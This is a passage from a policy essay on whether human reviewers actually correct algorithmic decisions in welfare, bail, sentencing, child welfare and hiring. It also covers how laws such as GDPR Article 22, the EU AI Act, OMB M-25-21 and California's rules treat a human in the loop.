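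Such a reviewer cannot check the model's reasoning. She knows that a computer has marked the application as suspicious but doesn't know where to look, so she can only reassess the whole thing. If the score is high because of a mistyped income, she may spend her time on the childcare invoices and never find the mistake.

She is even less likely to notice discrimination. Amnesty International found that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Each flag might look reasonable by itself, since any application can contain something worth checking. The pattern appears only when someone compares flag rates across thousands of files, which is the institution's job, not the individual reviewer's. Reasons for each score would have helped in the Netherlands if they had listed nationality, but they would help less with a model that used a substitute for nationality,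 such as postcode.

Other reviewers have information but little power to act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a digital rights publication, frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The system confused both clerks and the unemployed from the start, and the rules made a person's profile difficult to change.

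Outsiders could not easily find the errors either. The labour ministry classified the algorithm as "not public information" and refused to disclose it until an administrative court ruled otherwise in 2016, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

Under the Polish rules, a clerk who thought a profile was wrong might leave it in place to avoid a difficult procedure, so a low number of overrides may not mean that staff trust the computer too much, as critics often assume. She could also influence the result earlier by choosing a different preset answer during the interview, which would not be counted as an override. Training her to resist automation bias would do little while changing a profile remained so hard.

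Some British councils used software to assign risk scores to people who claimed housing and council tax benefits. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that officers could raise a score but not lower it. Officers therefore had no way to correct scores that were too high, and they could still introduce errors by raising scores that were right.

### Explanations and the Joint Research Centre experiment

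Green cites several experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's use of an algorithm's predictions. Explanations sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another study, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Perhaps reasons make a result look as if someone has already checked it.

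*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested explanations that revealed an actual defect. The researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. They used the results to train software that predicted how well a person would do. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these participants. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had actually performed.

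About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also graded each characteristic, with a plus sign beside "male" and a minus sign beside "female".

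Neither the warning nor the grades made the professionals more cautious. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Critics of human oversight can cite this as evidence that reviewers do not stop discrimination, but not that they defer blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even where the algorithm is more accurate. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) likewise wrote in a summary that the overseers "largely ignored AI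 advice". The professionals gave the AI's advice little weight, whether it was discriminatory or fair.

It is also debatable whether the discriminatory advice was wrong. The generic model predicted performance correctly in about 91% of cases and the fair one in about 85%, although the researchers did not test either model on a separate group of people. Gender and nationality appear to have helped predict performance in this sample. A participant who rejected the generic AI's preference for men would have treated applicants more fairly but might have earned less.

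Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that reviewers' motives matter as well as their attention. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer like this may see the discrimination and let it pass because she does not think correcting it is her job. The interviewees also wanted feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm.

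### Selective adherence

Some experiments find no automation bias. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a second experiment gave the same result.

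This is good evidence against the idea that people defer to advice because it comes from a computer. It is weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors, since a reviewer who follows bad advice from software only as readily as from a colleague still lets the mistake through. How often reviewers accept bad advice overall is more useful to an agency estimating how many wrong scores will survive review than how software compares with a human adviser.

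The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that predicted poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to accept advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype selective adherence. They later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the bias depends on circumstances and might return as memories of the scandal fade.

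Selective adherence can make review unfair even when it reduces errors overall. Suppose software wrongly flags 50 claimants from the majority and 50 from a minority. A caseworker corrects 40% of the errors in the first group and 20% in the second. She catches 30 of the 100 errors, but 30 majority claimants and 40 minority claimants still lose their benefits. Her review created this disparity, and an agency that recorded only the overall catch rate of 30% would not notice it.

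Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study also tended to choose the kind of applicant they had earlier said they preferred. But these preferences influenced participants who decided alone about as much as those who had an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a fair AI might help people discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate baseline to depart from, but they found no sign of this.

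In a more recent experiment at the University of Washington, participants followed the software much more closely. They chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow a biased recommendation without rejecting a better candidate. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, and participants had their own opinions about which of these mattered. People may follow an algorithm most closely when nothing else in the file favours a different choice.

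The best evidence from a working agency that reviewers can catch errors is an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool by De-Arteaga and colleagues. According to Green, it found that child welfare staff were able to override many of the tool's mistakes. Staff who screen reports of neglect have the details of the report as well as the tool's score, so they can compare the two. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

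## What happens when reviewers overrule an algorithm

Like the 10% estimate in Loomis, an override rate does not show whether reviewers picked the right cases or which way they changed them. If two judges each overrule a bail algorithm in 20% of cases, one may be releasing people the algorithm would have kept in jail, while the other jails people it would have released. US courts are a good place to study these differences because their records often contain the score, the judge's decision and what the defendant did next.

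### Kentucky's default of release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can go home until trial. Many judges set money bail, and defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that Kentucky has scored defendants for this purpose since 1976. The version in use in 2011 had 12 questions and gave, for example, seven points for a new charge while another case was pending. Judges saw only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In the months before June 2011, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those cases.

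In June 2011 a new state law required judges to consider the risk level. It also made release without money bail the default for low and moderate risk defendants, though judges could depart from it by giving a reason. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. In a policy brief, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 points, while the actual increase was four points.

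This law changed several things at once, so comparing the years before and after it can't separate their effects. The comparison also can't show which departures were mistakes, since a judge who sets bail for a low-risk defendant may know something the score leaves out. But the drift back towards old practice looks more like habit than case-by-case correction.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) isolated the effect of the law's recommendation. Kentucky already had the scores before June 2011, and its method of predicting risk had not changed. Albright could therefore compare defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, who now came with a recommendation of leniency, with those just above it, who did not. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the cutoff by 30–40%.

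Albright explains the judges' decisions as a way to avoid blame. A mistake is visible when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have turned up for trial. A recommendation lets the judge share responsibility with the legislature. Albright infers this motive from the pattern of decisions, and the estimate applies best to cases near the cutoff. If this explanation is right, an override rate partly measures how exposed to blame reviewers feel, and an agency could change the rate without making reviewers better at spotting errors.

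### Overrides that serve another purpose

Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first tested whether the scores influenced judges by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of all the people recommended for one.

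Stevenson and Doleac then compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who weren't, before and after the scores were introduced. Judges had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, which left total incarceration unchanged. If the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but the study found no robust evidence that it did.

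Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so young offenders get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by four.

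Many of these overrides count as errors if they are judged only by how well they predict crime. A judge could reply that a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk, as the Wisconsin court accepted in Loomis. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version of the paper, strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. A legislature has to decide whether it wants that trade-off before it can say whether Virginia's judges used their discretion badly.

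The comparison around the cutoff is convincing for people near it but provides little evidence about those far from it. The before-and-after comparison is valid only if sentences for the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Neither method can identify which individual overrides were right. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges' use of the scores varied widely, and statewide averages obscure that variation. The scores may also have been of little use. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

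### Different treatment at the same risk level

When a judge follows the recommendation for only one of two people with the same score, the difference in treatment comes from the judge. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) looked for such differences in 383,080 Kentucky bail decisions about male defendants, made by 563 judges between July 2009 and June 2013. After a change in the law, judges overrode the default of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

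Differences in charges and criminal records explained little of this change. When Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month, most of the change disappeared among low-risk defendants. Judges in whiter counties had followed the new default more closely, so white defendants gained more from it even where each judge treated everyone alike. Among moderate-risk defendants, decisions by the same judge still showed a racial gap that had not existed before the law. Albright suggests that judges may read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

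Albright calls this evidence suggestive. A judge hears from a court officer before setting bail, and the data may not record everything that affected the decision. The analysis does not compare what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether the harsher decisions were less accurate. Still, the evidence makes it hard to assume that a reviewer will even out an algorithm's effects across racial groups.

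In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, though their estimates don't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

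### How many judges beat the algorithm

To find out whether overrides are correct, researchers need a decision with one measurable aim. Bail comes closer to this than sentencing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were about equally common, and together they affected 18% of cases.

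Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues ask what would have happened if the algorithm had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 would have missed court or been arrested than of the judge's 80, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. The comparison requires both to release the same number, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she chooses well.

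The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift, so different judges see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate how the whole group would have behaved had everyone been released.

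Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The 90% figure also appears in the journal version of the paper (2025).

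Override rates would not have identified the good judges, who overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that a defendant might harm someone. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the good judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

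This is the strongest evidence against relying on overrides, but it depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. Under only the crudest best-case and worst-case assumptions about what jailed defendants would have done if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The narrower estimate depends on the extrapolation across judges being sound, though it barely changed when Angelova and colleagues tried other methods and definitions of misconduct. They also compare judges who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone, which does not show whether the city's judges would do better or worse with no algorithm. Randomised trials of pretrial scores address that question more directly.

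### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when their software malfunctioned. They take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to investigate. The county's Family Screening Tool scores each call from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

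After the tool's launch in August 2016, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* recalculates what the scores should have been and compares them with what staff did. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

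Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. Some of these mistaken labels may have led to investigations that were justified anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of calls overall.

Judges in Maryland made roughly the opposite mistake when clerical errors distorted the sentences recommended by official guidelines. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they tended to discount recommendations that were too high but accept those that were too low for violent offences. Reviewers who catch errors in one direction may therefore miss errors in the other.

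The Allegheny result also concerns a particular kind of error. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the model would have produced with the correct data. Staff noticed that the software had miscalculated, but it is harder to establish whether they could tell when a correctly calculated score was still wrong about a family. The later decisions to open cases provide only partial evidence on this.

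It helped that staff had the original records as well as the caller's account. Those records still showed a family's history where the software had read a zero. Staff also had time to look, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have made staff trust the wrong scores more, as in the experiments Green cites.

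The evidence on race is encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that decisions based on the Allegheny tool's predictions would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous predictions. This compares the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the county before and after it introduced the tool, and finds only a slight fall in the investigation rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children. Both results can be true if workers cancelled out a bias that the tool would otherwise have added.

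A more recent field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), found that giving staff access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Staff seem to have used the score to correct their own judgments, reconsidering assumptions about a Black family when the score was low. The researchers note that these workers already wanted to treat families more equally, so the effect may not occur in agencies where staff have different attitudes.

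### When overrides help

Allegheny's call screeners and the mid-Atlantic judges differed in several ways, and no study discussed here tests those differences separately. Comparing the two groups still gives some idea of what useful overrides require.

Independent information probably matters most, but it has to bear on the outcome, and the reviewer has to know how much weight it deserves. The judges had facts that the algorithm ignored, and most of them used those facts badly. Angelova and colleagues cite a related finding that an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' diagnoses, on average, only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

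Reviewers also have to be able to see an error to correct it. If the score on the screen implies that a family has no history with the agency but the file contains three earlier reports, a reviewer who opens the file can see that the score is wrong. A bail score is harder to check because it is a forecast. If it gives a defendant a 20% chance of missing court, nothing in the file contradicts it at the time of the decision, and whether the defendant later turns up doesn't prove it wrong either. This may be why reviewers can do well when software is broken but badly when it works as intended.

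Reviewers need time to check an algorithm's output. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A court that wants judges to contribute information that is unavailable to the algorithm would have to give them a chance to gather it.

Feedback plausibly helps reviewers, but the evidence for this is less direct, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* does not list it among the likely reasons for the staff's success. The weaker judges' reaction to a single violent arrest suggests that news of individual failures can make decisions worse. Summaries of many cases would be safer, particularly if they compared a judge's results with the algorithm's at the same release rate.

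A court could use such comparisons to let the best judges override freely and restrict the others. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every reviewer, because the freedom to override helps the most skilled judges but leads most of their colleagues into error. Yet even with more than three years of records, their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to sort judges reliably into the two groups. A court could more easily teach all its judges which facts predict misconduct, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail, and then measure whether their overrides improve.

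## How adding a human step takes systems outside legal safeguards

Some legal protections apply only when a decision is fully or mainly automated. A benefits agency whose software suspends payments automatically has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. If the agency instead sends the software's scores to a caseworker who confirms nearly all of them, it can argue that a person now makes the decisions and that the article no longer applies. Claimants may then lose the same payments without the protections for automated decisions.

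Green's argument about false assurance depends on what people believe about the reviewer. This problem would exist even if nobody felt reassured, because the wording of the law lets the agency escape its duties. The agency also has a financial reason to do so, since testing, audits and appeals cost money, while a human step costs little if staff already handle the files.

Lawmakers need a threshold for when safeguards apply, because even a spell-checker plays some part in benefit decisions, and nobody would gain from an impact assessment of it. But if the threshold depends on whether a person is involved, organizations can avoid the safeguards by adding a person, which is easier than making the algorithm less influential.

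### "Solely" and "materially influencing" in EU law

Regulators don't let organizations avoid the "solely" condition in Article 22 by having a person rubber-stamp decisions, but a caseworker may read every file attentively and still be swayed by the score. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who consider the legal distinction between automated and human decisions too simple for this reason.

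The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. Its draft would have replaced the existing rule, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then dropped the change from their own draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

The AI Act has a different threshold. Article 6(3) exempts a system used for a sensitive purpose from the high-risk rules, including the oversight duties in Article 14, if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance by not "materially influencing" decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so one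 that scores them for benefit fraud stays high-risk even if caseworkers review the scores.

Software that translates an asylum seeker's documents is more likely to be exempt, since the Act's preamble gives translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. But an official who can't read the original won't notice if the software has left out a "not". Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk don't include its tendency to cause automation bias. The provider also assesses whether the system is high-risk before selling it, although customers determine how closely officials check the output.

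### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

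An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the software's score the same weight as an interview, although the score can still have more influence on the result. If interviewers give nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10 while the software's scores range from 1 to 10, its scores will mostly determine the ranking.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters kept enough discretion to exempt them. Outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to say so or explain why.

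### "A principal basis" in US federal policy

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them for harm, train the staff who use them, ensure suitable human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate.

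OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision. These uses include detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and translating for interactions that directly inform a decision. An official can determine in writing that a system does not meet the definition of high-impact.

Human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-impact systems, so an agency that cites its reviewers to avoid that category also avoids the duty to train them and make sure their oversight is suitable. The agency has less to disclose too, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report on testing, operator training and appeals only for deployed systems that they themselves consider high-impact.

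The memo's wording gives agencies little support for this. OMB wrote that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The Biden administration's policy also used the phrase "a principal basis", which the law and policy site Just Security argued need only mean an important factor, not the predominant one. On that reading, an agency has to show that the output matters little to the decision, not just that a person reviews it.

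In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's work gives the decision its own justification. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a system.

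OPM's test requires more than a reviewer's presence, because it describes what the official has to do. But agencies apply it to a whole category of uses before any official has reviewed anything. And an official who reviews only the ten applicants that the software recommends cannot independently assess the others. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that AI summaries and recommendations would logically greatly influence who gets the job.

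A review that starts out independent may not stay that way. Spatola found that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. An agency that classifies a system only at the start would miss this change.

### The Department of Homeland Security

In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the technology supports decisions but is not their principal basis.

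One of them is ELITE, which Palantir supplies to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In its *AI Use Case Inventory*, DHS says ELITE uses AI to extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. DHS adds that officers "review and validate the AI-driven outputs before determining actions" and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes a broader tool, citing reporting on internal ICE materials. According to that reporting, ELITE can map potential deportation targets, compile dossiers on them and give a confidence score for a person's current address. Later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas.

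Both descriptions could be accurate. M-25-21 applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, and it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a language model extracts the addresses and ordinary software draws the map, DHS can assess the extraction and leave out the map. Still, officers choose which door to go to based on the extracted address. They might catch a wrong address when they validate it, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information about the tool's accuracy or its safeguards for human review.

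In September, Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, attacked the department's reasoning as a whole in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Froude calls it a myth that people can review an AI's output and act on it without being influenced by it. Taken alone, this argument is too broad. It would make nearly every AI tool high-impact, because everything people read influences them to some degree.

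Froude's example of border surveillance towers is stronger. The towers detect people, vehicles and animals and alert border agents. DHS rates them as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. An agent may well notice that the software has mistaken a cow for a person. But agents can't watch the entire border, so the alerts determine where they go. Many of these encounters would not have happened without an alert, so the alert is an important factor even when the agent decides carefully whether to arrest anyone.

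DHS sometimes chooses the stricter category. It classed the "Hurricane Score", a one-to-five rating of how likely noncitizens were to abscond, as high-impact until ICE retired it. In July 2026 DHS moved an airport security tool into the same category. In that update, however, Customs and Border Protection moved its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" system to a lower category without giving a reason, and erased what it had reported about safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

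The department's internal rules offer only weak protection in these cases. FedScoop reported that a January 2025 directive forbade staff to rely on AI as the "sole basis" for enforcement actions, a condition that almost any involvement by an officer could satisfy. A revised version took effect in September 2026. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), it lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. Such a waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so it can't override M-25-21. That memo also allows waivers, but the chief AI officer has to justify them with a written risk assessment of the specific system and publish a summary.

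### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but would not say how it weighed the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

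The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the difficulty was whether a SCHUFA score counts as a decision when someone else uses it. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, continue or end a contract. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The judges feared that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work. SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision, and the bank could say that a person had. The bank also would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

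This approach depends on how the bank uses the score rather than on the clerk's authority. But the court took the finding of strong reliance from the referring German court and did not say how much reliance is enough. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is ambiguous evidence of reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing a score, the score changed little, but if they would have refused only 40, the score largely determined the outcomes.

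The judgment also leaves room for dispute when one organisation both calculates the score and uses it. A benefits agency that calculates its own fraud scores could argue that the court was addressing cases with three parties, and that its caseworkers make the decisions. A claimant could answer that a score on which caseworkers draw strongly has the same effect whoever calculated it. The claimant's reading better fits the court's worry about circumvention.

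### British and Californian definitions

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful, so they could tighten or loosen the test.

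The same Act makes full automation easier. An organisation can generally automate a significant decision that doesn't use sensitive data if it tells the person about the decision, lets them make their case and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. British organisations therefore have less reason to add a nominal reviewer. But they can still avoid these safeguards if they persuade a regulator or court that their reviewer's involvement was meaningful.

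California's privacy regulations define human involvement more specifically. They cover businesses that use technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means using its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who has the authority to reject a score but never analyses it does not qualify.

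An earlier draft of these regulations also covered systems whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the privacy agency removed that part in 2025. Under the final version, a business whose reviewers do all three things does not have to notify people about the technology or let them opt out, even if the output still sways most decisions.

| Rule | What determines whether it applies | Who judges this first | Position in December 2026 |
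|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether a person takes a real part; after SCHUFA, also how strongly others draw on a score | The organisation | In force |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | The system's task and its influence on decisions | The provider | Matters from 2 December 2027, when the rules for sensitive uses begin |
| Local Law 144 | The weight the employer gives the score | The employer | In force |
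| M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | The agency | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the safeguards |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement is meaningful | The organisation | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | What the reviewer knows, does and has authority to change | The business | In force; businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |

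Of these rules, only California's specifies both what the reviewer must do and what she must be authorised to do. But a reviewer can meet its conditions and still make decisions worse. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, whose overrides generally made decisions less accurate, would probably satisfy California's definition if it applied to courts.

An organisation is the first to decide whether the legal duties apply to it, and outsiders can seldom observe its reviewers at work. California's employment discrimination rules avoid this problem because, since October 2025, they have covered systems that either make a decision or "facilitate" a human one, so an employer does not escape them by adding a recruiter.

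## How blame moves from system designers to reviewers

Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud software without testing it and gives a caseworker two minutes per file. The software wrongly flags a claimant, the caseworker confirms the suspension, and the claimant loses her rent money. The software and the caseworker both helped cause the harm, but the agency's director had far more power to prevent it, by testing the software or allowing more time. If the agency reprimands the caseworker and keeps the software, the person with the least power takes the blame. Green argues that human oversight mandates encourage this because they make the reviewer the official safeguard, which gives leaders and vendors someone to blame.

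### Air France Flight 447

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator. One of her main cases is an Airbus A330 that crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009. The plane's computers normally overrule any move by the pilots that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up. This time the protection failed:

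1. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed that reading, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computers stopped preventing stalls.
2. A junior pilot pulled the nose up. The remedy for a stall is to point it down, but he had spent most of his flying hours in planes that pilots mainly monitor.
3. Two pilots moved their control sticks in opposite directions. The design gave neither of them any physical sense of what the other was doing.
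4. The wings' angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move, the warning came back.
5. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots' mistakes contributed, but Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The official French report listed the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which leaves only the pilot formally at fault when it does.

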